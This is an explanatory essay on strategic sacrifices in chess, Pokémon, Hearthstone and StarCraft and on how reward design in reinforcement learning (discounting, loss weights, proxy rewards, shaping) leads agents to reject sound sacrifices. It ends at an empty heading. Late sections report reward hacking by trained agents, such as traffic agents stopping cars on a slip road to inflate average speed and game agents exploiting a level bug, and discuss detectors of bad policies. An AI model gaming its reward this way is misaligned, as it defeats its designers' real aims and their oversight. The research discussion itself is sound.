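# Strategic sacrifices in games, and reward functions that count them as losses

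## What is a strategic sacrifice, and when is it the right move?

In many games, a player can improve the odds of winning by first giving something up. A chess player lets the opponent take a rook because checkmate follows two moves later. A card player gives up health to draw an extra card. In a strategy game, a player builds workers in the opening minutes and accepts a small army. Chess players call the first a sacrifice, and the word fits the other two well enough.

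Sacrifices now matter in practice to people who train game-playing programs. Programmers often give such a program a running score, and they naturally lower it whenever the program loses a piece, a soldier or some health. A good sacrifice then lowers the score just as a careless mistake does.

### Agents, rewards and aims

A common way to train such a program is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries things, receives numbers in response, and shifts towards whatever brought higher numbers. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the field's standard textbook.

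The *agent* is the player, in this case a program. The *state* is the situation in which it has to choose, such as the position on a chessboard and whose turn it is. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. After an action, the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that is negative if the reward is a punishment.

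The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. Programmers usually shrink the later ones. They multiply each reward by a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and set somewhere from 0 to 1, once for every step that the reward lies in the future:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return. Training pushes the policy towards a high expected return, so in principle an agent can learn to accept a loss now for a bigger gain later.

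The *true objective* is what the designer wants from the agent, usually winning the game. A *proxy reward* is a measurable stand-in for it, such as health, score or the number of enemies killed. In chess the usual proxy is material, which players count in points, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The player with more points usually wins, but points don't decide the game. The study notes *3.2 Goals and Rewards* give the proper reward for chess as +1 for a victory, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and warn that an algorithm rewarded for capturing pawns may pursue them even when doing so loses the game. Some chess programs have trained on results alone in this way, but many other agents train on a proxy or a mixture of the two.

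### Sacrifice, blunder, exchange

A *strategic sacrifice* is a deliberate, avoidable loss that raises the player's chance of achieving the true objective. Suppose that in some state *s* the player can choose between actions A and B. Action A is a strategic sacrifice if

proxy reward of A now < proxy reward of B now, and

chance of winning after A > chance of winning after B.

The first condition compares A with an alternative, so a sacrifice need not give the agent a negative reward. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of small arcade-style games designed to mislead game-playing programs. In one of them, SisterSaviour, the player meets three hostages and can kill each one for 2 points or rescue each one for 1. Rescuing all three gives the player the power to defeat the enemy guarding them, which is worth another 14 points, while a player who kills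 them lacks that power and loses the game. Rescuing is a sacrifice even though it never loses points, because after the third hostage the rescuer has 3 points and the killer has 6.

The second condition is about chances, so the result of a single game is weak evidence of whether a sacrifice was right. If keeping a rook wins 40 games in 100 and giving it up wins 55, giving it up is right, even though the player still fails to win 45 times. The chances also depend on how the player continues. Offering a rook at the start of a forced checkmate is a good move for a player who has seen the checkmate, but a player who hasn't seen it just loses the rook.

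"Winning" can also mean getting the best result still available. In a 1942 game against the American grandmaster Samuel Reshevsky, White was three pawns down and moved his queen to a square where Reshevsky had to take it. The capture left White without a legal move, so the game was a draw by stalemate. On the +1, 0, −1 scale, White turned a probable −1 into a 0 by giving up his strongest piece.

A *blunder* meets the first condition but not the second, because the player loses something and has a worse chance of winning than before. The proxy reward at that moment can be the same for a blunder and a sacrifice, since a queen is worth 9 points whether the player gave it up for checkmate or overlooked a threat to it. In an *even exchange*, both players lose pieces of the same value in the same skirmish, such as a queen each, and the material balance ends where it began. An exchange can also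 be good or bad strategy, but it causes no lasting loss in the material count. If every available move loses the same piece, losing it is not a sacrifice, because the player could not avoid the loss.

### Fourteen points for a checkmate

The chess *clearance sacrifice*, in which a player gives up a piece to move it out of the way of their other pieces, is a good example because it is short and involves no uncertainty. White has a rook on f7, a queen on the diagonal that runs up to g8, and a knight one move away from f7. The black king is on h8. White's rook blocks the queen's diagonal and occupies the square the knight needs. The game ends 1.Rf8+ Rxf8 2.Qg8+ Rxg8 3.Nf7 mate.

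| White's move | Black's reply | White's material | What White has gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to f8, check | Rook takes rook | −5 | f7 is empty and the diagonal to g8 is open |
| Queen to g8, check | Rook takes queen | −9 | The black rook no longer guards f7, and it hems in its own king |
| Knight to f7, checkmate | None | 0 | The game |

Black's only alternative on the first move is to take the rook with a bishop, which lets the queen give checkmate on g8 immediately. Black's second move is forced, because another white piece guards the queen and so the king cannot take it. White gives up a rook and a queen, worth 14 points in total, captures nothing, and wins. Judged by material alone, White's first two moves look terrible and the winning move changes nothing.

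White takes no risk in this example, but many sacrifices are risky. In *The Art of Sacrifice in Chess*, written in the mid-1930s, the Austrian grandmaster Spielmann (2015) sorted sacrifices by how far the player can foresee the return. In a *sham* sacrifice, the player either regains the material through a series of forced moves or gives checkmate. Spielmann wrote that in such cases "there is no sacrifice, only an advantageous business deal". In one of his examples, after the opening moves 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Nc3 Bc5, White can take the pawn on e5 with a knight, lose the knight, and then push a pawn to d4, where it attacks a bishop and a knight that Black cannot both save. A more famous sham sacrifice ended the 2016 world championship. Magnus Carlsen put his queen next to Sergey Karjakin's king, and Karjakin resigned because either way of taking it allowed checkmate on the next move.

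In a *real* sacrifice, the player cannot calculate the consequences and has to rely on judgment. The player gains advantages such as faster development (getting the pieces off their starting squares and into play) or an exposed enemy king, and must turn them into something solid before the missing material decides the game. Spielmann called risk the hallmark of the real sacrifice. He included nearly all gambits, which are openings where a player offers material, usually a pawn, for quicker development. Against Jorgen Moeller in Gothenburg in 1920, Spielmann let Black win his queen and had only a knight and a bishop in return. For a stretch of moves he was far behind on points, with no proof that he would ever catch up. But those two pieces were active and the black queen was out of play. He trapped it on move 21 and won on move 28.

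The clearance sacrifice is a sham sacrifice under this scheme because it ends in forced mate, although Spielmann also lists "line-clearance" and "vacating" sacrifices among the real ones. A clearance sacrifice can be either, since "clearance" describes how the sacrifice works, while "sham" and "real" describe how sure the player can be of the return.

The boundary between real and sham sacrifices also depends on the player. If a real sacrifice is one whose consequences the player cannot work out, a player who calculates further will find fewer of them in the same positions. The opponent matters as well. Keene (2013), in *Sacrificial rite*, a piece for The Spectator, attributes to Spielmann the belief that a sacrifice's power comes from dazing and confusing the opponent, not necessarily from being sound. A sacrifice that loses against perfect defence can still be the best practical choice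 against a human with five minutes on the clock, though it would be a poor choice against an opponent who is never confused.

### Losing a unit

In games other than chess, a player often gives up a whole fighter, sometimes the one that is acting. The Pokémon move Explosion is an especially clear example. Each side in a Pokémon battle normally has up to six creatures. A creature that runs out of health faints and takes no further part, and a side with none left loses. According to Pokémon Database's *Explosion (move)*, the current version has a power of 250 and an accuracy of 100, and it makes the user faint.

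*Explosion in GSC*, Jorgen's strategy guide to Pokémon Gold, Silver and Crystal, describes several reasons to make a sacrifice. The main one is to remove the single enemy that stands in a teammate's way. Suppose a player hopes to win with Charizard, but the opponent's Starmie can stop it. The player sends out Cloyster, which scatters spikes that hurt most enemies as they come in (flying ones are immune). The opponent brings in Starmie to clear the spikes, and Cloyster explodes on it. Each side has lost one creature. By a simple count the exchange is even, and by a score that tracks only the player's own losses it is plainly bad. But the player benefits, because with Starmie gone, Charizard is free to sweep through the rest of the opposing team.

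Explosion can also be a last resort against an enemy that has made itself too strong to fight normally. It lets the player bring in a fresh creature without exposing it to an attack on the way in. It can also simplify a game the player is already winning, which Jorgen compares to trading pieces in chess.

The same guide has examples of sacrifices that go wrong. Gengar often uses Explosion to get rid of Raikou, but the move may take as little as 86 per cent of a typical Raikou's health. Raikou, the faster of the two, can then heal with Rest, and the player has lost Gengar for nothing. If a teammate has already wounded Raikou, the same move is a sound sacrifice. Ghost-type creatures are immune to Explosion, but the user may still faint.

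Whether a sacrifice is the right move depends on the rules of the game as much as on the position. Bulbapedia's *Explosion (move)* says that in the first two generations of the games, an opponent lost its turn if the exploding creature moved first. Since the third generation, the other creatures can still attack. Through the fourth generation, Explosion also halved the target's defence when damage was calculated, which made its 250 power in Gold and Silver effectively 500. The fifth generation removed that bonus. The player still loses a whole creature, as in the earliest games, but now gets less in return. An agent that learned a rule such as "exploding is good" or "fainting is bad" in one version would need to revise it in the next.

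The defender can also make a sacrifice to protect a teammate. A player who sees an Explosion coming for a valuable Zapdos may switch in Vaporeon to take the blast, if Vaporeon matters less in that battle. In the older Red and Blue games, players liked to use a sleeping or almost dead creature for this. Jorgen is cautious about doing the same in Gold and Silver, where fewer creatures are beyond saving and a player who guesses wrong loses one that might still have been useful.

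Sacrificing a unit can also gain information. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the British defence ministry's science laboratory, describes the "fog of war" in many strategy games, in which players see only their own units and whatever enemies are within those units' sight and range. A cheap scout that dies inside the enemy base still shows the player what the enemy is building. Whether that was worth losing the scout depends on whether it changes what the player does next.

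### Trading health for power

Here the player keeps the unit but gives up part of its health. The Pokémon move Belly Drum takes half of the user's maximum health and raises its attack to the highest level the rules allow, six stages above normal. According to Bulbapedia's *Belly Drum (move)*, the loss rounds down, so a creature with a maximum of 301 loses 150, and the move fails if the user has less than half of its maximum health left or if its attack is already at the highest level. The on-screen description in the Ruby and Sapphire versions, recorded in Pokémon Database's *Belly Drum (move)*, calls this a sacrifice: "Maximizes ATTACK while sacrificing HP" (health points).

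Belly Drum does no damage, so by any count of health the player is worse off on the turn it is used. Snorlax gives up half its health for strength that helps only if it survives to attack. In Gold and Silver, a Snorlax that has used Belly Drum can end a game almost at once if the opponent has no quick way to knock it out. Cloyster can stop it by moving first and using Explosion, which knocks out Snorlax but sacrifices Cloyster. Whether Belly Drum was the right move therefore depends largely on whether the opponent still has Cloyster or something like it. The Stimpack in StarCraft II is a similar sacrifice, in which a soldier loses health to move and fire faster.

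In Hearthstone, a digital card game in which a player loses when their hero's health reaches zero, players who choose the Warlock class can make a strategic sacrifice every turn. According to Hearthstone Wiki's *Warlock*, a player who uses the class's power, Life Tap, draws a card, loses 2 health and spends 2 mana, the currency used each turn to play cards. The page adds that this may look like a bad trade, and that many newer players dislike the class at first because it hurts itself so much. Yet players widely rate Life Tap among the strongest hero powers. The extra card every turn means that the Warlock always has something to play. Decks full of low-mana creatures use it to keep refilling the table, while slower decks use it to build a large hand, which lets them play creatures such as the Mountain Giant as early as the fourth turn.

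This works because the true objective depends only on whether the hero's health stays above zero, so a hero with 12 health is as alive as one with 30. A player can trade away health until the opponent is able to take the remainder in one attack. At that point, giving up the same 2 points may lose the game. Hearthstone Wiki accordingly recommends fast, aggressive decks against Warlocks, since an attacker can hit after every Life Tap, and notes that healing cards are especially valuable to the class. A Warlock under heavy attack should therefore often avoid using the power, while one facing a slow opponent can use it quite freely.

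### Paying now for a delayed effect

In the remaining kind of sacrifice, the player loses no units or health but spends resources on something that isn't useful yet. This choice is central to real-time strategy games such as StarCraft, in which both sides gather resources, build bases and fight without taking turns. A worker takes resources that could have gone to the army, and it fights badly, but it brings in more resources for as long as it survives.

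Whether this is the right move depends on timing. Suppose a worker costs 50 units of ore and gathers one unit per second. After 30 seconds, the player has 20 units less than if they hadn't bought the worker. After 50 seconds, the worker has gathered as much ore as it cost, and after three minutes the player is 130 units ahead, enough for soldiers they could not otherwise have had. But if the enemy attacks at 30 seconds and the player is one soldier short, buying the worker was a mistake.

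Goodman and colleagues mention research programs that play StarCraft and MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game for academic use, by choosing among ready-made tactics such as "build economy", "worker rush" and "defend against incoming attack". Building an economy works well against an opponent who is doing the same. Against a worker rush, an immediate attack with the workers a player has from the start, the player may never benefit from that investment. The program therefore has to learn which tactic suits each situation, because neither saving nor spending is always right.

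Anderson and colleagues isolated the problem in another of their games, Invest, where the player can spend collected points for the chance of a larger reward later. The game has no army or base, so all the difficulty comes from the delay between the immediate drop in score and any reward.

### Why designers penalise losses anyway

Although there are many good reasons to lose something on purpose, most losses in games are plain mistakes, so it makes sense to train an agent to avoid them. In almost any chess position, a player can put the queen where a pawn can take it, and doing so nearly always loses the queen and, a little later, the game. Walking into enemy fire or falling into a pit is usually a mistake too. Anderson and colleagues observe that rewards in games are typically well defined, with gaining score as good and losing lives or getting hurt as bad, and they count this among the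 reasons researchers like to use games as tests. They also point out that an agent that has met a deadly object does well to form a general rule of avoiding it. Avoiding losses causes trouble only in the few critical situations where taking a loss is the better move.

Penalizing lost pieces also gives the agent earlier feedback. Under the rules of chess, the agent gets no reward until the game ends, and it must then judge dozens of moves from a single number. If it loses points as soon as it loses a piece, it gets an immediate and usually correct signal that something went wrong.

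Goodman and colleagues note that most strategy games and wargames allow a natural running score, which falls with friendly casualties and lost equipment and rises with captured territory. But that score can be misleading in the short term. A commander may have to send units into combat, knowing that some will not come back, "as an investment for a longer-term payoff" such as a strategic location. An agent that follows the immediate score would keep its troops safe and never capture that location.

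Casualties in a wargame can also be part of the true objective rather than a proxy for it, since the designers may want a particular outcome with as few deaths and as little spending as possible. Designers often combine such aims into a single scale of victory points. Goodman and colleagues warn that a badly balanced scale can lead to unexpected and implausible behaviour. If taking a hill earns 10 points and each lost unit subtracts 2, an agent gains by taking the hill with four units lost but should decline if it would lose six. Before choosing the numbers, the designer should decide whether losing six units for that hill would be a sound sacrifice or a waste.

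## Why does a reward for immediate gains count a sacrifice as a mistake?

Any reward that subtracts losses as they happen makes a sacrifice look bad at first. That alone does no harm, since a large enough gain later makes up for the loss. The reward is faulty when a sacrifice wins the game but still lowers the return. This can happen because the gain comes so late that discounting shrinks it to almost nothing, because the reward doesn't count what the player gained from the sacrifice, or because the designer weighted losses more heavily than gains. These faults need different fixes. A fight between two soldiers shows all three and is small enough to work out by hand.

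### Two Marines and a Stimpack

The Marine is the basic human soldier in StarCraft II. It has 45 health and deals 6 damage with each shot, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022), a study of agents that fight in teams. A Stimpack takes 10 health from a Marine and makes it attack and move 50 per cent faster for 11 seconds, according to the fan-written StarCraft Wiki.

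To keep the sums simple, let each Marine deal 1 damage per time step, never miss, and stay under the Stimpack's effect for the whole fight. If neither Marine uses a Stimpack, both die at step 45. If one does, it starts with 35 health and deals 1.5 damage per step, so it kills its opponent at step 30. By then it has lost another 30 health, and it survives with 5. (Whole shots of 6 damage give the same answer. The faster Marine needs eight shots, and its opponent has time for only five.)

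Suppose the designer scores the duel by damage dealt minus health lost. The table adds a third choice, using two Stimpacks at the start. According to StarCraft Wiki, in the original StarCraft a second dose taken before the first wears off reduces health again but adds no further speed.

| Choice | Damage dealt | Health lost | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Stimpack | 45 | 45 | 0 | Both die |
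| One Stimpack | 45 | 40 | +5 | The user wins with 5 health left |
| Two Stimpacks | 37.5 | 45 | −7.5 | The user dies at step 25 and the opponent survives |

Without discounting, this reward ranks the three choices correctly, even though it subtracts the same 10 points for the useful dose and the wasted one. The penalty for lost health helps, because if the designer scored only damage dealt, using no Stimpack and using one would tie at 45.

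### The payoff comes too late

Now discount the rewards. The Marine pays 10 at once. At each of the next 30 steps it deals 1.5 damage and takes 1, a net gain of 0.5. Counting the first of those steps as the present one, its return is

−10 + 0.5 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ²⁹)

Without a Stimpack, every step brings 1 point of damage dealt and 1 of health lost, so the return is 0 whatever γ is. Using the Stimpack gives a higher return only if the sum in brackets exceeds 20, which requires a γ of slightly more than 0.97. At 0.99 the return is about +3.0. At 0.95 it is about −2.1, so an agent that has learned the duel perfectly will refuse the Stimpack and die together with its opponent. It refuses because later gains are discounted so heavily that the half-point it would gain on the last step counts for only 0.11.

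The *horizon* is how far into the future rewards still noticeably affect the agent's choice. A common rule of thumb is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives 20 steps for a γ of 0.95 and 100 for 0.99. Even without discounting, the Stimpack takes 20 steps to make up for the initial loss, so a horizon of 20 is too short.

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) call this kind of threshold the *subjective discount* of a reward. It is the smallest discount factor for which the reward leads to the intended policy at that value and at every higher value up to the one the agent uses. For the duel it is about 0.97. Their experiments suggest that a low threshold is useful for more than sacrifices. They drew about 10 million random rewards for a small grid in which the agent should reach a goal and avoid lava, and about 5,000 of them led to the intended policy. Among those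 5,000, the agent generally learned faster with rewards that had a low subjective discount.

A designer can also lower the threshold without changing γ, by giving some of the reward sooner after the action that earns it. Sowerby and colleagues tested this in a corridor of 60 squares with the goal at one end and a subgoal every three squares. When every subgoal had the same reward, the subjective discount was about 0.95. When the rewards rose towards the goal, it fell to about 0.82. In the duel, a designer could reward the Marine for firing faster as soon as it does so. Extra rewards can change which play is best if chosen carelessly, and potential-based shaping is designed to prevent that.

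The other repair is to raise γ. In games with finitely many states and actions, the agent's best policy under discounting is also its best policy in the long run whenever γ is high enough. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls the threshold above which this holds the *Blackwell discount factor*. Finding it takes some care, because a policy that is best at one discount factor may not be best at a higher one. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) calls a discount factor "myopic" when it is too small for the agent to assess the value of its actions properly. By that standard, 0.95 is myopic for the duel, although it might be high enough for a game in which every loss leads to a gain within three steps.

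A designer may choose not to set γ close to 1 because common learning methods settle faster with a smaller γ, as Sowerby and colleagues point out, or because the agent should hurry. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to make language models reason in fewer steps. Too much discounting would favour quick wrong answers, but the paper proves for a small example that above a certain γ the best policy is the most accurate one, or the shortest if several tie for most accurate.

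A designer may also choose a short horizon for safety. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that trains the agent to maximise only the reward for the present step, so that it has no incentive to carry out a long plan for exploiting the reward. To keep useful plans possible, an overseer adds a reward to each action based on how much it seems to improve the agent's prospects. With γ at 0, the step on which the Marine uses the Stimpack earns −10 + 0.5 = −9.5, against 0 for an ordinary step, so the overseer would have to add more than 9.5 for the agent to use it. The agent then depends on the overseer for foresight and will make exactly those sacrifices whose value the overseer recognises.

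### The reward leaves out what the player bought

A Stimpack also makes a Marine run faster. Suppose a Marine uses one to reach a narrow pass before the enemy does, and the enemy turns back before anyone fires. If the reward is damage dealt minus health lost, the Marine scores −10 for saving its base, but would have scored 0 for standing still. Raising γ to 1 doesn't change this, because there is no later reward to count.

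Several of the sacrifices described earlier also gain something that few running scores measure, such as the information that a doomed scout gathers or the path that an exploding Cloyster clears for a teammate. Sometimes the reward counts such a gain indirectly. If holding the pass lets the Marine deal 20 extra damage a minute later, the damage score will eventually include it. Whether the sacrifice gets credit for that damage again depends on whether the horizon is long enough.

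Economists have studied a workplace version of this problem since 1991, when Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the result to AI systems. In their model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The agent acts partly on the evaluation and partly on the designer's real values, in proportions λ and 1 − λ. If the designer gives a quality the weight w, the agent gives it

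- (1 − λ)w if the evaluation leaves it out, and
- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures it and rewards it with weight r.

Relative to what the designer wants, the agent always gives the least weight to the qualities its reward doesn't measure, so it puts too little effort into them, and sometimes none. A game-playing agent that starts from random play has only the values its reward gives it, which corresponds to a λ of 1. It therefore gives zero weight to anything unmeasured, as with the Marine at the pass.

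Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable. They prove that the agent's work will be worse than the best possible, but not by how much. The proof assumes that the work has at least two qualities and that the evaluation misses at least one. Many games don't meet that assumption. In chess, a designer who rewards only the result leaves nothing out. The omission arises when the designer replaces the result with a running score, or adds such a score and lets it outweigh the result.

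### Losses weigh more than gains

A cautious designer may multiply the agent's own losses by some weight *w* before subtracting them. Without discounting, the duel with a Stimpack then scores 45 − 40*w*, and walking away scores 0. If *w* exceeds 45/40, or 1.125, the agent scores higher by avoiding a duel it would win.

With w at 1.2, for instance, the agent scores −3 if it fights with the Stimpack, −9 if it fights without it, and 0 if it leaves. Fighting with the Stimpack still scores higher than fighting without it, because losing 40 health is better than losing 45 at any positive weight. A designer who tested the agent only in fights it could not leave would see it use the Stimpack correctly every time and find nothing wrong.

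Overweighting and discounting can together make the agent refuse the winning duel, even when neither setting looks extreme and the agent would fight under either one alone. With a weight of 1.1 and no discounting, the duel scores +1. With the same weight and γ at 0.99, it scores about −0.6, so the agent refuses. The break-even weight at that γ is about 1.08.

The weight w can also be too low. In the team fights of *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game*, agents earn rewards for damage, for kills and for defeating the whole enemy team, and the reward is never negative, so w is in effect 0. If those agents could use Stimpacks, losing 10 health would not directly reduce their reward. They would still avoid the double dose, because dying early means dealing less damage. But against an enemy with only 5 health left, a Stimpack saves the Marine less than 2 health and takes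 away 10. With w at 0 and any discounting, the agent would use it anyway to collect its damage points slightly sooner. A penalty for lost health would prevent this.

The right weight depends on the true objective, which in a wargame may include saving lives. Goodman and colleagues describe putting off the choice by training several policies that are best in different senses, such as one that keeps casualties and fuel use low and another that accepts more of both to put more of the enemy's forces out of action. A commander can then look at what each policy does. In the duel, this would mean training agents at weights of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 and seeing that the one trained at 1.2 never fights.

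### When is a sacrifice worth its price to the agent?

The duel is one case of a more general sum. Suppose a sacrifice costs *c* in reward now and raises the chance of winning from *p* to *p + d*. A win is worth *W* and comes *k* steps later whether or not the player makes the sacrifice. All other rewards are equal. The return from the sacrifice, minus the return from the alternative, is

−c + γᵏ(p + d)W − γᵏpW = γᵏdW − c

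so the agent chooses the sacrifice only if

γᵏ × d × W > c.

The original chance *p* drops out, so only the improvement *d* matters. A designer who wants to win would accept the sacrifice whenever *d* is above zero, but the agent accepts it only when *d* exceeds the higher threshold set by the condition. A long delay makes γᵏ small, a reward that gives nothing for winning sets *W* to zero, and a heavy weight on losses raises *c*.

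Suppose a sacrifice loses 1 point of reward immediately and raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, with a win worth 10. The expected gain is 2 before discounting and 2γᵏ after a delay of k steps, so the agent accepts the sacrifice as long as γᵏ is above one half. With γ at 0.99, it accepts delays of up to 68 steps. The table gives the longest delay the agent will accept for several discount factors and increases in the chance of winning, with the same loss of 1 and a win worth 10.

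| γ | +11 points | +20 points | +50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 steps | 6 steps | 15 steps |
| 0.95 | 1 step | 13 steps | 31 steps |
| 0.99 | 9 steps | 68 steps | 160 steps |
| 0.999 | 95 steps | 692 steps | 1,608 steps |

The agent rejects any sacrifice that raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points or less, whatever the delay, because 0.1 × 10 is no more than the 1 lost in the sacrifice. It will therefore never choose a sacrifice that raises the chance from 50 to 58 per cent, even if that is the best move on the board and γ is 1.

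A larger *W* lowers that bar, but a higher γ can do more to extend the acceptable delay. When γ is 0.99, raising the value of a win from 10 to 100 extends the acceptable delay for the 20-point sacrifice from 68 steps to 298. Leaving the win at 10 and raising γ to 0.999 extends it to 692. A designer whose agent refuses long-term sacrifices may therefore gain more from raising the discount factor than from increasing *W*. If the agent refuses small improvements, the designer has to change *W* or the penalty.

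The size of the material penalty relative to the reward for winning matters too. If a chess agent loses 1 unit of reward for every point of material it gives up and receives 10 for winning, it won't play even the forced checkmate described earlier, because the sacrifices subtract 14 and the win adds only 10. Neither risk nor delay explains this choice, since the checkmate is certain and only three moves away.

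If the designer rewards only winning, *c* is zero and every sacrifice with a positive *d* passes, however long the delay. Agents can still fail to learn such moves under a correct reward because of how they explore and learn.

### Why a reliable measure fails at these moves

Designers choose rewards such as material or health because they correlate with winning. A mismatch between the reward and the aim is usually called *reward misspecification*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy reward as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes as the true objective would. By this definition, a proxy that ranks nearly all moves correctly is still misspecified if it ranks a few incorrectly.

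Such a proxy can correlate strongly with changes in the chance of winning and still misjudge sacrifices. In an invented example, ordinary players make 1,000 moves. In 900 of them, nobody loses a piece and the chance of winning stays the same. In 98, a player loses a piece by mistake and the chance falls by 20 percentage points. In the remaining 2, a player sacrifices a piece and the chance rises by 50 percentage points. Each move gets a reward of −1 if it loses a piece and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and the change in the chance of winning is about 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the reward penalizes both sacrifices even though they raise the chance of winning.

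An agent that maximises this reward stops losing pieces, so it avoids the 98 blunders but also misses the 2 sacrifices. Avoiding the blunders gains it 98 × 0.2 = 19.6 expected wins, while missing the sacrifices loses it 2 × 0.5 = 1. The agent plays much better than the people it replaced, which is a strong argument for penalising lost pieces. But all of its remaining mistakes in this example are missed sacrifices, and training it longer on the same reward will not remove them.

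*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by this kind of correlation. According to the paper, designers usually imagine some ordinary way of behaving, called the *base policy*, and pick a reward that tracks the true objective under it. The proxy must correlate positively with the true objective over the states and actions that the base policy produces, but the two may differ by any amount where that policy rarely or never goes. Most people rarely play sound sacrifices, so these moves have little influence on the correlation a designer would measure.

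This problem is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, by which a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Material is a good guide to who is winning among ordinary players partly because they aren't trying to maximise it. An agent that chooses moves by their effect on material avoids rare queen sacrifices as well as common blunders.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often a plausible proxy causes harm. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations, covering road traffic, a pandemic, insulin for a diabetic patient, and the Atari shooting game Riverraid. They sorted the flaws into wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope. A reward with the wrong concept measures a different quantity instead of the intended one or leaves out a penalty, while one with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too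 small an area or too short a time. These categories roughly match the faults in the duel, although a short horizon comes from the discount factor rather than the reward itself.

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. It fell in one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with wrong concepts, and the only one with wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the flaws, but they do show that a flawed reward often does no damage. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving and penalised it for shooting, although destroying enemies earns points in the game. Larger agents shot less often, survived much longer and scored more, because the plane also earns points by passing checkpoints. A penalty on a useful action had turned out to be harmless, at least for agents that played as intended. (Some instead found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the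 level.)

Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, over 30 runs for each agent. The correlation was clearly positive in most cases, but the true reward could still fall. The pairs with the highest correlations caused no harm, so the measure is somewhat informative. But a correlation across whole runs is a poor test for sacrifices, because two policies that differ in a single move of a long game can have nearly the same average score, even though that move may decide who wins.

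*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a paper about language models, describes a flawed reward as a weighted average, with weight α on what the designer really wants and 1 − α on a feature that only tends to accompany it. In a game, the first could be the chance of winning, and the second could be 1 if the player keeps a certain piece and 0 otherwise. Suppose the player wins 80 per cent of the time after sacrificing the piece and 50 per cent after keeping it. With α at 0.75, the sacrifice scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 and keeping the piece scores 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.625, so the worse move gets the higher reward even though three-quarters of the weight is on winning. The sacrifice scores higher only if α is above about 0.77.

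Most theory about Goodhart's law deals with options that score high on the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers what happens as an agent selects ever higher proxy scores. In what the paper calls the benign case, true values vary more widely at the extremes than the proxy's errors do, and further selection keeps improving the results. If the errors are more extreme, further selection first becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest scores go to options that the proxy badly overrates. The proxy underrates a sacrifice, however, so the sacrifice never ranks near the top. Even in the benign case, the best move may therefore be among those the agent has rejected.

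### Nothing looks wrong

Moves that a reward overrates tend to be easy to notice. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. The larger agents stopped their own cars on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to slow down for them. Average speed rose, but anyone watching the simulation could see that the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived.

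The fault is much harder to see in an agent that refuses the Stimpack. It fights sensibly, takes no needless damage and ends the duel in a draw. An observer has to know that another choice would have won, and in a complicated game that may require a stronger player than the agent. The learning curve doesn't reveal the fault either. With γ at 0.95, refusing gives the highest return available, so the curve rises and levels off as it would in training without the fault.

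Definitions of reward hacking can also miss this failure. Laidlaw and colleagues count an agent as hacking its reward only if it does worse than the base policy on the true objective. They chose this threshold deliberately, to exclude results that are merely mediocre. The agent in the invented example, which avoids 98 blunders and misses 2 sacrifices, is far above the threshold.

Their remedy has a similar gap. They subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from the base policy's, and this works well against exploits. In one version of the traffic simulation, the base policy scored about −2,300 by the true reward, and the agent without the penalty scored about −57,000. With the best form of the penalty, the agent scored about −1,150, close to the −930 of an agent trained on the true reward. But the penalty is heaviest on behaviour that the base policy almost never shows.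 If the base policy is a cautious player, that behaviour includes sound sacrifices, so the penalty would discourage them further. This would be less of a problem with a base policy copied from strong players who do sacrifice.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing each one with a trusted policy that people had judged acceptable, though not optimal. Their detectors measured how differently the two policies chose actions. The results were uneven even for visible misbehaviour, and every detector did little better than chance on at least one task. The comparison could also favour an agent that misses a useful sacrifice. If the trusted policy never uses a Stimpack, an agent that also avoids it will look normal, and the detector will flag one that wins by using it.

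## Can damage be penalised without changing which play is best?

Yes, a designer can penalise damage as it happens without changing which play is best, as long as the penalties add up to the same total however the agent plays. The standard way to do this is *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced with a proof in 1999.

The designer first gives every state *s* a number Φ(s) (phi), called its *potential*. This could be the player's health, the material on the board, or any other rough estimate of how good the state is. Whenever the agent moves from a state *s* to a state *s′*, it receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

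F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ is 1, this is the change in potential. If the potential is health, the agent's reward falls by 10 when it loses 10 health and rises by 10 when it heals 10.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the theorem that adding F preserves the set of optimal policies, those with the highest expected return. The theorem applies to whatever reward the designer started with, so any fault in that reward remains, as with the damage score that stops a Marine from using its Stimpack. The examples here therefore start from a reward for winning.

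### Why the charges cancel

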